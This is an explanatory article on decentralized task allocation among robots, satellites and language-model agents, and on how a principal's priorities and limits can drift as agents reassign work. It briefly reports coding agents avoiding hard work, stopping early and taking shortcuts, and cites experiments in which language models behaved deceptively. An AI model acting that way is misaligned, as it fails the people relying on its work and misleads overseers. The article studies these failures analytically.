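# Keeping human-assigned goals intact when AI agents redistribute tasks among themselves

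## What does it mean for a person's goal to survive when agents reassign the work?

Task allocation is the problem of deciding which member of a group does which piece of work. In robotics and artificial intelligence, the members are machines or programs. When allocation is decentralized, they divide the tasks through local decisions and messages to one another, without a central planner, and often divide them again when a machine fails or a new task appears. A person still sets the goal at the start, but the group can divide the work efficiently and still do something other than what that person wanted.

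An agent is a machine or program that takes in information and chooses its own actions without step-by-step commands. The principal is the person or organisation that sets the goal and on whose behalf the agents work. A task is a unit of work that an agent can complete, and a constraint is a condition on how, when or by whom a task is done. Binding constraints forbid an action until the condition is met. Others are considerations that an agent weighs, such as a preference for saving fuel. Agents that compete for tasks also need a common measure of a task's value. Each agent computes a number for the value of taking the task, called a score or bid, and announces it to the others.

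Perone and Hays (2026), in *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems*, give a concrete score. Their satellites keep track of nearby spacecraft and debris, and each observation is a task. A satellite scores a target as

S = Σ λₖ sin θₖ / r

where r is the distance to the target, λₖ is the uncertainty about the target along one of six axes of position and velocity, and θₖ is the angle between that axis and the line of sight. Close targets score high, and so do targets about which the satellites know little, provided the viewing angle lets them learn more.

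The satellites' goal is to keep the uncertainty about every object below a threshold, and the formula is a proxy for that goal. Perone and Hays measure the uncertainty with Shannon entropy, but they did not use entropy to choose targets because it ignores distance and viewing angle. The formula worked well in simulation, with a better trade-off between fuel and uncertainty than existing methods. Still, the agents compete over a number designed to track the goal, so what they pursue could differ from the goal even before any task is reassigned.

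### Why leave out the planner

A central planner with full information usually finds the better assignment, but getting that information to it is difficult. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) points out that central allocation concentrates communication, computation and authority in one place. A team that depends on one place stops when that place fails or falls out of range.

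Distant spacecraft have a pressing reason to reassign work among themselves, because a signal to or from Earth can take minutes or hours. Since July 2023 NASA has tested decentralized software on Starling, a group of four small satellites. The software starts from a task list, combines each satellite's priorities with what it can observe, and plans for the whole group. The satellites used it to decide among themselves which measurements of the upper atmosphere to make, and if one had failed, the other three could have finished the job. In later tests, NASA (2025) let a satellite that detected a spike in plasma density switch on its own radio and alert the others, and the group then drew up a joint observation plan.

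Speed matters more with drones. Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service, which spent 41 days fighting a moorland wildfire near Bolton in 2018, has tested a swarm of self-coordinating drones meant to find and suppress fires early. If an operator had to reassign each drone by hand, the swarm would respond more slowly.

Teams of language-model agents, programs that act by reading and writing text, now work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a person states a goal in ordinary language and a lead agent turns it into a list of tasks. Its teammates can then claim the next free task on their own and message each other directly, while a file lock stops two of them from claiming the same one. This is a mixed case because the team still has a lead. Cursor, a software company, at first used no lead. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running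 autonomous coding* that its coding agents began with equal status and claimed work in a shared file, because the right way to divide a large project was not obvious in advance.

### Announcing, bidding, awarding

The basic pattern predates these systems. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) modelled it on contract negotiation. For each task, a processor in the network, or node, acts as either manager or contractor. The manager assigns the task, monitors its execution and handles the results, while the contractor carries out the task. The roles are temporary, and a node often holds both at once for different tasks.

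Smith's worked example is a simulated sensor network that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25, the manager, broadcasts a task announcement with four entries: a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding (a sensor and a position in area A), the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. The sensor nodes rank the announcements they receive by distance, since a nearby manager means fewer communication problems. Node 42 bids and lists three sensors. Node 25 uses a different criterion, choosing a set of contractors that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and sends node 42 an award that names two of the three.

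A contractor that wins a task may split it, announce the parts and award them to other nodes, acting as the manager of those subcontracts. This makes the network robust, because no single node's failure can block the negotiation and a manager whose contractor fails can announce the task again. It also separates whoever set the task from whoever carries it out. Smith required a contractor that receives a termination message to end its outstanding subcontracts too, so a cancellation also reaches the subcontractors. The protocol has no such guarantee for conditions on the work. It fixes which entries a message has but leaves their content to the user, so a limit set on the original task reaches a subcontractor only if someone has programmed the contractor to pass it on.

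Later methods remove the manager and let the bidders agree on the winner. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes auctions of this kind.

### Handing over an action or a result

An award can contain detailed instructions or very few. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) argued in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* that the notion of an agent working on someone's behalf needs a theory of delegation. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) treated a task as a pair (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action should bring about. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and expects only execution, as in "Fly this route at 60 metres and photograph every waypoint." In open delegation,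 the client leaves part of the task unspecified, often by naming g and letting the contractor find an α, as in "Find out whether the fire has crossed the road."

Doherty, Landén and Heintz, in *A Distributed Task Specification Language for Mixed-Initiative Delegation*, turned the theory into working software for unmanned helicopters. They write a request as Delegate(A, B, task, constraints). Under closed delegation, B commits to A's plan α. Under open delegation, B may substitute a plan α′ if B believes it achieves the same goal and A agrees that it is viable. When B delegates part of the task onward, the new request may include constraints inherited from the old one as well as its own, which Smith had left to the user to handle.

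In principle, only open delegation gives an agent room to reinterpret a task, because it lets the agent choose the means. An agent with a closed task can do it badly or fail to do it, but can't choose how. In practice, Falcone and Castelfranchi note, some openness always remains because an autonomous agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. They also describe a kind of order that only looks closed, of the form "if it is the case, do x". Even if the order specifies the action exactly, the contractor decides whether the condition has been met.

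Principals accept the openness because they often lack the local, current knowledge needed to specify a task fully. But a more capable agent is also more likely to return something its client did not expect, which can be welcome. A contractor trying to be useful may do exactly what the client asked (literal help), do more (overhelp), or reach the requested result by a changed plan (critical help). It may even set the request aside to serve an interest the client had overlooked, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call hyper-critical help.

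If the client does not know how the contractor will do its part, and the contractor does not know the rest, nobody knows the full plan the two are carrying out. The principal then has no complete plan to inspect and has to judge the work by what the agents do.

### Four parts of intent, with a test for each

Intent is what the principal wants from the delegation, and it has four parts: the tasks, their priorities, the limits on how agents may do them, and the purpose behind them. Suppose a fire commander asks six drones to search twelve sectors of moorland, starting with those nearest the houses, and to stay out of the corridor where a helicopter is dropping water. The purpose is for ground crews to reach any new fire before it threatens people.

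To test whether the tasks survived, we compare the work assigned with the work done. Each of the twelve sectors needs a completed search, and no drone should have spent its flight on a sector that another had already finished, or on work nobody ordered. Robotics experiments measure this part most easily. In Lott and Honary's simulations, for example, a mission ends when robots have visited every target, and all targets count the same, so such results can't show whether a team would have respected a ranking.

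Priorities matter when the drones cannot do everything at once. The team need not finish the sectors in exactly the commander's order, since a drone may sensibly search a minor sector on its way. But the team fails if it does an important task late or never because agents spent their time on less important ones. This test requires a usable ranking, and Smith doubted that a single number could provide one. He noted that a numerical priority assumes that all nodes agree on what makes a task important and that importance has only one dimension.

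A single breach of a limit is a failure, so searching eleven sectors well does not make up for flying through the helicopter's corridor. A limit that only adds a penalty to an agent's score is therefore weaker than a binding constraint, because a valuable enough task can outweigh the penalty. Smith's protocol allows both. A node without a sensor is barred from bidding, whereas a long distance to the manager only lowers an announcement's ranking. When tasks change hands, a breach by the agent that finally acts still counts as a failure, even if no one told that agent about the limit.

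Purpose is the hardest part to test because instructions rarely state it in full. The test needs a case where following the wording of an instruction would defeat its purpose. Suppose the wind turns and the fire spreads toward a campsite in the sector that the commander ranked last. Drones that follow the ranking pass the test for stated priorities but fail the test for purpose. A drone that departs from the ranking to search the campsite is giving critical help. The purpose survives if the principal, told what the agents knew at the time, would accept the outcome as what they had wanted. An experimenter has to write the purpose down beforehand, or almost any outcome can count as a success in hindsight.

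### How intent can fail without a disloyal agent

Priority drift happens when the order in which agents act departs from the order of importance the principal set. For example, the commander puts the houses first, but one drone passes its sectors to another in a list without the ranking, so the second drone starts with the nearest sector.

Emergent reprioritization is priority drift that happens when the agents' local rules combine to produce a new order that no agent chose. Each of the six drones bids highest on the sectors it can reach soonest. The houses are far from all of the drones, so the drones search them last.

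Smith noticed related problems in a 1980 simulation. Its nodes worked through their contracts in order of receipt, so an urgent task could wait behind trivial ones, and a task could go without bids because the idle nodes all ranked it low. Lin saw something similar among Cursor's coding agents. With no hierarchy, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work continued for long periods without progress. Lin gives no counts, so the report shows that this can happen but not how often.

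Consensus failure, by contrast, is a fault in the agents' information. Their records of who has which task differ, so tasks are done twice or not at all. For example, if drone 1 claims sector 4 but the message never reaches drone 2, both search it. If each drone's record assigns sector 5 to the other, neither searches it.

The problem is different when an agent pursues a goal of its own. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, in which the agent's motives differ from the principal's. Falcone and Castelfranchi expressly set it aside. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though it cites experiments in which language models behaved deceptively under test. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine replacing every agent on the team with one that follows the same rules but wants nothing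 for itself. If the houses still come last, disloyalty isn't the cause, and making the agents more loyal would not help.

The cause of the caution in Cursor's agents is harder to identify. Most of the coordination problems went away when Lin's team split the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which only complete them. That suggests the cause was how the agents were organised. But Lin also found that some models stopped early and took shortcuts more than others did, so part of the caution may have come from the models.

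## How do agents divide and redivide tasks without a central planner?

In Smith's contract net, a manager collects the bids for a task and picks the winner. If a team has no managers, the agents must find the winner themselves. Each agent can keep a table of the highest bid it knows of for every task and who made it. The agents exchange entries until their tables agree.

Choi and colleagues designed two algorithms of this kind. In the simpler one, the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA), an agent holds at most one task at a time. It computes a bid for every task, rules out those for which its table already holds an equal or higher bid, and claims the remaining task on which its own bid is highest. It then records that bid in its table and sends the entry to its neighbours, the agents it can currently reach. If a neighbour's table holds a lower bid for the task, the neighbour replaces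 it with the new one. A fixed rule, such as preferring the lower agent number, settles ties. An agent that finds itself outbid drops the task and bids on another.

With CBAA, the agents have to agree only on the winning bids. Other methods require the team to agree first on the facts, such as where every vehicle and target is. That can take a long time and a lot of data, as Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) note in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*. Two drones using CBAA can disagree about where the fire is and still end up with different sectors, although the bids that determined those sectors may be based on a wrong map.

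### Building a bundle

The value of a task often depends on what else the agent is doing. A drone that flies to sector A first will reach sector B later, and B may be worth less by then. Some older auctions handled this by letting agents bid on combinations of tasks, but twelve sectors already make 4,095 combinations.

Choi and colleagues' second algorithm, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), avoids this. Each agent builds a single bundle, which lists the tasks it currently claims in the order it added them. It also keeps a path, which lists the same tasks in the order it will carry them out. The two orders can differ because a drone may claim a valuable distant sector first, then add a nearer one to visit on the way.

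To choose the next task, the agent works out how much each candidate would add to the score of its path:

cᵢⱼ = maxₙ [ S(pᵢ ⊕ₙ j) − S(pᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is agent i's current path, S is the score of a path, and pᵢ ⊕ₙ j is the same path with task j inserted at position n. The agent tries every position, and the best result is the task's marginal score, which the agent uses as its bid. It considers only tasks where its bid beats the one in its table, adds the task with the highest bid to its bundle, and records itself as the winner. It then recomputes all the marginal scores, because the path has changed. It stops when the bundle is full or it can't win any more tasks.

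No messages pass during this phase, so several agents will often claim the same task.

### Comparing the tables

The agents then exchange three lists: the winning bid for each task, the agent that made each winning bid, and time stamps for the sender's most recent news of every other agent, direct or relayed. Agents need the time stamps because news may pass through several of them. If drone 2 tells drone 3 that drone 1 holds sector 4, drone 3 needs to know whether drone 2's news of drone 1 is more recent than its own.

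For each task, the receiver applies one of three rules:

- **Update:** it copies the sender's entry, for example because the sender claims the task with a higher bid.
- **Reset:** it clears its own entry, leaving no winner and a bid of zero.
- **Leave:** it keeps its own entry, because its information is at least as recent as the sender's.

An agent resets a task's entry in its table when the messages don't make clear who holds the task. For example, if two drones' tables each assign sector 5 to the other drone, a reset reopens the sector to bids.

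The two phases alternate until the tables stop changing. Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the scores, this always ends in a conflict-free assignment, in which no task has more than one holder. The exchange can require many messages, so *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) proposes a variant in which an agent transmits only when its own list of bids or winners has changed, and otherwise listens.

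### Why losing one task releases the later ones

An agent that loses a task must also give up every task it added to its bundle afterwards, even if no one has outbid it on those. An example shows why. Two agents compete for tasks A and B, each worth more the sooner an agent reaches it. Agent 1 values A at 8, and B at 7 if it goes straight there or 6 if it goes to A first. Agent 2 values A at 9, and B at 5 if it goes to A first.

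| Stage | Agent 1's bundle | Agent 2's bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Both build bundles | A (8), B (6) | A (9), B (5) |
| They exchange bids | empty | A (9) |
| Agent 1 rebuilds | B (7) | A (9) |

When they compare tables, agent 2 sees that agent 1's bid of 6 for B beats its own 5, so it drops B. Agent 1 sees that agent 2's bid of 9 for A beats its own 8, so it drops A. It then releases B as well and clears its own entry for B. When agent 1 rebuilds its bundle, it can't win A, but B is now worth 7 because it can go there directly. That beats agent 2's 5, so agent 1 wins B back at a higher bid.

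Agent 1's first bid for B assumed it would go to A first, which it was no longer doing. Johnson and colleagues explain that bids left over from the old bundle would be too low, and the team's performance could suffer. Suppose agent 2 had valued B after A at 6.5. Agent 1's old bid of 6 would have lost, and the two agents would have scored 15.5 in total. With the new bid of 7, agent 1 wins B and they score 16.

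The rule also means that losing one task can reopen bidding on many others. If an agent with five tasks loses the one it added first, it releases the other four for rebidding, and some may go to other agents. Agents usually add their highest-scoring tasks first, so low-scoring tasks come last in the bundle and are released when the agent loses any earlier task. This is harmless if the scores reflect what the principal cares about, but an important task with a low score will be among the most easily reassigned.

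### Agents on their own schedules

CBBA assumes that the whole team bids and compares tables in synchronized rounds. Johnson and colleagues considered several ways to do this on a real network and rejected them all. With a common clock, agents sit idle if the rounds are too long, and some miss the round if it is too short. Waiting for every agent to report doesn't work when a link may drop.

Their asynchronous version, ACBBA, lets each agent build its bundle and compare tables at the same time, on its own schedule. Because messages can then arrive late or out of order, each table entry records the winner, the winning bid and the time of that bid. Agents need to share only these three items per task to settle a claim. An agent forwards new information but does not repeat old information, and when it is unsure, it sends out its own entry for other agents to confirm. If an agent holds a task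 and receives a lower competing bid, it resends its own bid with a new time stamp to show that its claim still stands.

Johnson and colleagues had eight agents, each with room for five tasks, divide 35 tasks among themselves. Heavy message traffic lasted about a tenth of a second, and the agents stopped sending messages after 956. The researchers then started with ten tasks and added one every 0.2 seconds. Each new task took about 50 messages, and the agents settled who would do it before the next one arrived. When tasks were added every 0.05 seconds, the agents were almost always exchanging messages.

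A team in that position can't wait for everyone to finish bidding before it starts work, so each ACBBA agent tracks how long it has gone without news that affects its own table. Once that time passes a set limit, the agent assumes its bundle of tasks is settled, which is very likely but not certain.

### Four rival designs

Performance Impact (PI) works with costs. Zhao, Meng and Chung (2016), in *A Heuristic Distributed Task Allocation Method for Multivehicle Multitask Problems*, define the significance of a task as the amount by which a vehicle's total cost would fall if it gave the task up:

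w = c(a) − c(a without t)

Here c is the cost of carrying out a list of tasks, a is the vehicle's current list and t is the task. Another vehicle calculates the smallest increase in its own cost from adding t. If that increase is below w, the task moves. If drone 1 would save nine minutes by giving up a sector and drone 2 would need four more minutes to cover it, moving the sector saves the team five minutes. The significance of a task doesn't depend on the order in which the vehicle added its tasks, so a vehicle that loses one task keeps the others and recalculates their values. In the example above, agent 1 would have kept B throughout. The vehicles must share each task's significance, which vehicle holds it, and time stamps. They also pass on entries for tasks they can't do themselves. Otherwise a delivery of medicine could stay with its current holder because the only vehicles between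 it and a better-placed one carry food.

Zhao and colleagues describe CBBA's vehicles as generally selfish because each tries to reduce its own cost, while PI is designed to reduce the team's total cost. I would not put that much weight on this difference.

A CBBA bid is also an agent's contribution to the team's total score. PI adds a direct comparison between one vehicle's gain from giving up a task and another's loss from taking it on.

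In hybrid information and plan consensus (HIPC), an agent predicts what its teammates will do before it hears their bids. In Lott and Honary's implementation, each robot plans for itself and for the nearby robots whose behaviour it can estimate, dividing the tasks among them, and then keeps only its own part of the plan. The robots still send each other their claims, with winners, bids, time stamps and paths, to resolve conflicts. They also need similar information about where everyone is and what the tasks are, or the predictions will be wrong. Johnson, Choi and How (2014) extended the algorithm to teams with imperfect information. In their extension, an agent tracks wrong predictions and removes the ones that delay agreement. In Lott and Honary's version, a robot stops planning for a teammate that repeatedly departs from the robot's predictions, but still respects that teammate's claims.

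The clone-based Hungarian method (DMCHBA) needs no bids. The Hungarian method is a standard way to pair two equally large sets one to one at the lowest total cost. Since a robot may need several tasks, each robot makes copies of every team member until there are enough to cover the tasks, and fills any gap with dummy tasks. With four robots and ten targets, three copies of each robot make twelve, so two dummy tasks are added. Each robot then solves the whole matching itself, takes the targets assigned to its own copies, and puts them in a sensible order. If all the robots start from the same positions and the same list of targets, they all compute the same answer. The method depends on that shared information because the robots exchange no claims that could reveal a disagreement.

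In the decentralized genetic algorithm (DGA), each robot keeps a set of complete plans for the whole team, 30 of them in Lott and Honary's tests. It improves them over 25 generations by combining good plans, making random changes and repairing any plan that leaves out a target. Then it follows its own route in the best plan. The robots share routes that have changed, and each robot adds the routes it receives to its own plans if they help. Two robots may still follow different plans at the same time.

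The amount of information agents share also limits which goals they can pursue. Johnson, Choi and colleagues point out in *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions* that agents with the same information can cooperate on coupled objectives, where the value of one agent's work depends on what another does. An example is watching a fire from two sides at once.

### What sets off a new round

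When a team renegotiates its tasks at fixed intervals, most rounds change nothing. In *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aznar, Pujol and Díez, 2026), robots instead negotiate after events such as a completed task, a failed action or a new high-priority target. Each robot continually checks its own situation for these events. A fallback timer also starts negotiations, more often when the robots' claims conflict more. In the simulations, tasks appeared at unpredictable places and expired after a while, and each robot could do only one of the three kinds of task. The robots completed about as many tasks as teams that communicated heavily, often with a tenth of the network traffic.

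ACBBA agents normally drop a task only when another agent outbids them, so an agent with a full bundle can't take on a new task, even an emergency next to it. Johnson and colleagues added an "asynchronous replan", which lets one agent drop its whole bundle and build a new one while the others keep theirs. Under the original CBBA, the whole team would have to start again.

Losing an agent is harder to handle, because a crashed drone can't withdraw its claims, and those no one has outbid remain in the other agents' tables. The team needs another way to detect the loss and clear those claims, such as a time limit. DMCHBA has a similar weakness, since a robot that still counts a crashed teammate as part of the team will keep assigning it targets.

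A change in scores can also start a new round. In Perone and Hays's satellite system, a satellite's score for a target rises with the uncertainty about it, so observing the target lowers both. The satellite requests a switch when the score is falling too slowly to justify further observation and some object is still above the uncertainty threshold. All the satellites then clear their bundles and run CBBA again. A satellite that is still turning towards its target keeps it, because changing direction halfway would waste fuel.

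Perone and Hays expected longer bundles to help, since a satellite could plan an efficient route through several targets. In simulations with two satellites and eight other objects, bundle length made no significant difference. They suggest that the satellites replanned so often that they rarely got to the later targets. For their main comparison, they set the maximum to one target, so there were no later tasks to release.

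### Where the principal's wishes come in

Before any of these algorithms can run, someone has to turn the goal into a list of tasks, a way to score them and a set of constraints. The agents work only with those, not with the goal itself.

Someone must also decide when a task on the list is finished. Perone and Hays used the rate at which the score falls to decide when an observation was complete, because the uncertainty would soon have risen back above the threshold after falling below it. When new tasks appear during a mission, the agents' own sensors add them to the list. The fire commander who ordered a search of twelve sectors may then have drones working on a thirteenth that a heat detector picked out.

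The scoring function determines which tasks come first, and small changes to it can reverse the order. Zhao and colleagues give an example with one vehicle and four survivors. One survivor is three units of travel time away, and the other three are four, five and six units away in the opposite direction. If the vehicle goes to the single survivor first, it reaches the survivors at times 3, 10, 11 and 12. If it goes to the group first, it reaches them at 4, 5 and 6, and the single survivor at 15. The first route finishes sooner and uses less fuel. The second has a lower average waiting time, 7.5 against 9, which Zhao and colleagues chose as their measure because survivors' health gets worse while they wait. However, the second route makes the single survivor wait five times as long. Only the principal can say whether that is acceptable, but the engineer who picks the scoring function has already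 made the choice.

The satellites' score contains a similar choice. Perone and Hays multiply the value of each target by e^(−μL), where L is the total angle the satellite must turn to reach it and μ is a number they set. With μ at zero, turning doesn't lower the score, so the satellites use a lot of fuel. With a high μ, they observe almost nothing but the closest targets, and uncertainty about other objects grows. Perone and Hays chose 0.1 after comparing results for a range of values, and noted that the best value would probably change with the number of satellites and objects.

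Aznar and colleagues' robots score a task as 1/(d + ε), where d is the distance to the task and ε is a constant. A new high-priority target can start a negotiation, but its priority doesn't affect the score.

Even the choice of algorithm favours some goals over others. Lott and Honary compared five methods with four robots, ten targets and perfect communication:

| Method | Longest route by one robot (steps) | Total travel by the team (steps) | Computing time |
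|---|---|---|---|
| DGA | 21 | 50 | 1.35 s |
| DMCHBA | 22.5 | 70 | 5 ms |
| HIPC | 40 | 51.5 | 53 ms |
| ACBBA | 40 | 61.5 | 87 ms |
| PI | 48 | 56 | 166 ms |

These are medians, and the route lengths come from the 68 scenarios in which every method reached a stable assignment. DMCHBA spreads the work and finishes early, while HIPC reduces travel by giving more work to fewer robots. A commander who needs the last sector searched soon would prefer DMCHBA, and one short of batteries would prefer HIPC. DGA does well on both measures, partly because Lott and Honary could set it to optimize either one directly, but it needs far more computing time.

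Constraints can also be built into the scores. Perone and Hays give a score of zero to any target that a satellite may not choose. The satellite never claims that target because a bid has to beat the one on record, which is zero for an unclaimed task. Zhao and colleagues get the same result by giving an infinite cost to tasks that a vehicle can't do or can't reach before the deadline. Both methods work as binding constraints, unlike a finite penalty.

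This method can limit which tasks an agent takes, but not how the agent travels to them. In Lott and Honary's simulator, the allocation algorithm only picks a target, and separate software plans the route. If the fire commander's ban on the helicopter corridor exists only as a zero score for the sectors inside it, a drone could still win a sector on the far side and fly through the corridor to reach it. The route planner must therefore apply the ban too. The scores should also reflect the longer route, or the drone will bid as if the corridor were open.

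## What do these algorithms guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Two theorems describe what CBBA will do once someone has fixed the tasks, scores and constraints. One covers whether and how soon the agents agree, and the other covers how good their assignment is. Choi and colleagues published both in 2009. Brunet's 2008 master's thesis, *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*, gave earlier versions, along with examples of how they fail.

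Both theorems compare CBBA with a central greedy planner that holds every agent's scores. The planner makes the assignment with the highest marginal score in the whole team, recomputes the scores, and repeats until the bundles are full or no remaining task has any value to any agent.

### Agreement within a fixed number of rounds

The convergence theorem needs a condition on the scores called diminishing marginal gain: a task never becomes more valuable to an agent because the agent has taken on other tasks first. In symbols,

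cᵢⱼ(b) ≥ cᵢⱼ(b ⊕ k) for every other task k

where cᵢⱼ(b) is the marginal score of task j for agent i with bundle b, and b ⊕ k is the same bundle with k added at the end. A reward that shrinks with time usually meets the condition, since a drone that visits another sector first can't arrive any sooner. Much of the literature uses the name submodularity for a more general form of the condition, which also covers tasks that other agents hold.

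Suppose the scores meet this condition and stay fixed while the agents bid. Suppose also that the agents work in synchronized rounds, and that the network is static and connects them all, directly or through others. CBBA then reaches exactly the assignment that the central greedy planner would have made, in at most

T = N × D

rounds. N is the number of assignments and D is the network diameter, the number of hops a message needs between the two agents that are furthest apart. With ten assignments and a diameter of 3, the agents agree within 30 rounds.

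The proof follows the highest bid. Suppose the highest initial score in the team is drone 4's score of 20 for sector 7. Drone 4 adds its best task first, so sector 7 is at the front of its bundle, and there is no earlier task whose loss would force drone 4 to release it. No other drone can outbid drone 4, because the others' scores for sector 7 start at 20 or below and diminishing marginal gain stops them from rising as bundles grow. The fixed rule for ties settles any equal bids. Every drone learns of the winning bid within D rounds, and from then on the assignment is permanent.

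With sector 7 settled, the highest-scoring assignment among the remaining tasks becomes permanent within another D rounds, by the same argument. The greedy planner would also have made this assignment next. Repeating the argument N times gives the bound.

A team would need all N × D rounds only in the very unlikely case that each conflict started after the previous one had ended and was between agents at opposite ends of the network. Brunet expected the single-task algorithm, CBAA, to settle in two or three rounds in most situations.

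The agents also need a rule for stopping, because none of them can detect whether the whole team has settled. In the version of CBBA that Johnson and colleagues described in 2017, agents stop once more than 2D rounds have passed without a change in any bid, where D is the network's diameter. If D is 3, this adds at least six rounds.

Under these conditions, agents without a planner do no worse than they would with a greedy planner. Any loss comes from the greedy method itself, which never accepts a lower score now for a better total later.

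### At least half of the best total

If the agents also have accurate and consistent information, the total score of CBBA's assignment is at least half of the best possible total.

The argument is easiest when each agent takes one task. If the greedy procedure did not make an agent-task pair that appears in the best assignment, an earlier greedy pair blocked it by taking its agent or its task. That earlier pair scored at least as much, or the procedure would not have chosen it first. Each greedy pair contains one agent and one task, so it can block at most two pairs of the best assignment. The best total is therefore at most twice the greedy total.

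With bundles, the argument relies more on diminishing marginal gain. It also assumes that the bundles have room for every task and that an extra task never lowers an agent's score. If each agent kept the tasks it won and also received its tasks from the best assignment, the combined plan would be worth at least as much as the best assignment.

Suppose drone 1 won sector 5, one of the extra tasks, but the best assignment gives that sector to drone 2. Drone 2 could have bid for the sector when drone 1 won it, so the sector was worth no more to drone 2 than drone 1's winning bid. It can't be worth more to drone 2 now that drone 2's bundle is longer. Each extra task therefore adds at most its own winning bid, and all of them together add at most CBBA's total. So again the best total is no more than twice what CBBA achieves. Brunet reached the same bound differently, by showing that CBBA builds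 an assignment the way a standard heuristic for the travelling salesman problem builds a tour.

CBBA really can come close to half. Take two agents with room for one task each, and these scores:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10.1 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 0.1 |

The highest score is 10.1, so agent 1 gets A. Agent 2 is left with B, which adds 0.1, for a total of 10.2. Swapping the tasks would give 20. Compared with that swap, the greedy procedure gains 0.1 on A and loses 9.9 on B. Brunet wrote the same pattern with an arbitrarily small number in place of the 0.1, which brings the ratio of the greedy total to the best total as close to one half as desired. No guarantee above one half is possible without knowing more about the scores.

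Task B has a holder, and the assignment is free of conflicts, but agent 2 will do it at a hundredth of the value agent 1 offered. If B is the search of the sector beside the houses, the commander gets a total value that satisfies the theorem, but that sector is barely searched. The bound limits only the loss in total value, so it doesn't protect any individual task. The convergence theorem does protect one task, the one that attracts the highest bid. But bids combine a task's importance with factors such as distance, so this may not be the task the principal cares about most.

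On average, the results are much better than half the best possible total. Brunet ran 500 random simulations of CBAA for each team size and number of tasks from 1 to 40, with scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The average total fell less than 6% short of the best possible, and the gap was widest when there were as many agents as tasks. Brunet also derives an expected gap below 9% for agents and targets scattered uniformly over a square, with rewards that shrink with distance. A principal who sends out hundreds of similar missions can rely on these averages, but they don't guarantee that a single mission will cover a sector that must not be missed.

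Such bounds also influence which scores engineers choose. *Non-Submodular Maximization via the Greedy Algorithm and the Effects of Limited Information* (2022) notes that greedy selection reaches about 63% of the best value when the score is submodular and the only limit is on how many items to choose. According to the same paper, results like this have motivated the frequent use of submodular scores, such as measures of how much information an observation provides. *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (2026) also assumes a submodular score for its bidding algorithm. It is reasonable to want a score that makes proofs easier, but ease of proof is unrelated to whether the score matches the principal's goal.

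### Wrong maps and moving scores

Like CBAA, CBBA still produces a conflict-free assignment when the agents' maps differ. The convergence proof depends on which score is highest, not on whether the scores are correct. Brunet showed this formally by replacing the table of true scores with a table of the scores the agents actually compute, which leaves the rest of the proof unchanged.

When the agents' scores are mistaken, the half bound applies only to the total of those mistaken scores, and the true total can be far lower. Suppose drone 1 has an old map and bids 12 for a sector whose true value to it is 1, while drone 2 correctly bids 10. Both drones agree that drone 1 has won, and nothing in their tables looks wrong, but the team gets a tenth of the value it could have had. In Brunet's simulations of CBAA, large errors about the environment did not affect convergence but could significantly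 reduce the quality of the assignment.

Agreement among the agents is therefore weak evidence to a principal that they are doing the right thing. When the table settles, the agents agree on who has sector 4, but that assignment may still be wrong.

Scores that change during the bidding cause a different problem. An agent wins a task, its score changes, another agent outbids it, and the scores change again. Brunet called this churning and noted that in extreme cases the auction might never end. CBAA still converges with changing scores if no agent's bid for a task ever rises and any agent that can outbid another for a task will always be able to.

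Rewards that fade with time can meet both conditions, but scores that change in an emergency don't. When the wind turns towards the campsite, that sector's score should go up, probably by different amounts for different drones. The simple remedy is to take a snapshot of the scores and use it until the bidding ends. This restores the guarantee of agreement, but the agreed assignment may be out of date because the fire has moved. Brunet considered the snapshot good enough in most cases because agreement usually takes few rounds, and expected trouble mainly where communication is sparse.

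### When one task makes another worth more

Diminishing marginal gain fails in ordinary missions. Suppose a drone earns 50 points for each sector it searches and loses 1 for every extra kilometre it flies. Sector 1 is 20 km away and sector 2 is 22 km away, but they are only 3 km apart. At the start, sector 1 scores 30 and sector 2 scores 28. Once sector 1 is in the drone's bundle, sector 2 adds only 3 km to the route, so its score rises to 47.

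Johnson and colleagues list other common cases, such as tasks that need cooperation and scores that an agent estimates from random samples. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) notes that in many realistic problems a task becomes more valuable when other robots take on related ones, which removes the performance guarantee and can prevent convergence.

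This limits the kinds of goal that a principal can safely hand over. People often want things that are valuable in combination. For example, a firebreak with a gap in it may be worth very little, so the last section adds more value than all the others. A score that reflected this would violate the condition that both theorems require.

The failure can be dramatic even in a tiny team. Mirzaei and Esposito (2014), in *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols*, give an example with two agents and two items, A and C:

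| Round | Agent 1's bundle | Agent 2's bundle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (10), C (30) | C (10), A (20) |
| 2 | empty | empty |
| 3 | A (10), C (30) | C (10), A (20) |

Agent 1 starts with A, which raises the value of C to 30. Agent 2 starts with C, which raises the value of A to 20. When they compare tables, each has lost the item it added first, so it must also release the other item, even though its bid for that one was winning. Both bundles are empty, so the agents start again from the same scores and the cycle repeats forever.

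Johnson, Choi and colleagues (2012) explain in *Allowing non-submodular score functions in distributed task allocation* why such loops are hard to detect and break. A loop can involve any number of tasks and agents, and a team that escapes one loop can fall into another.

### Searching for auctions that never settle

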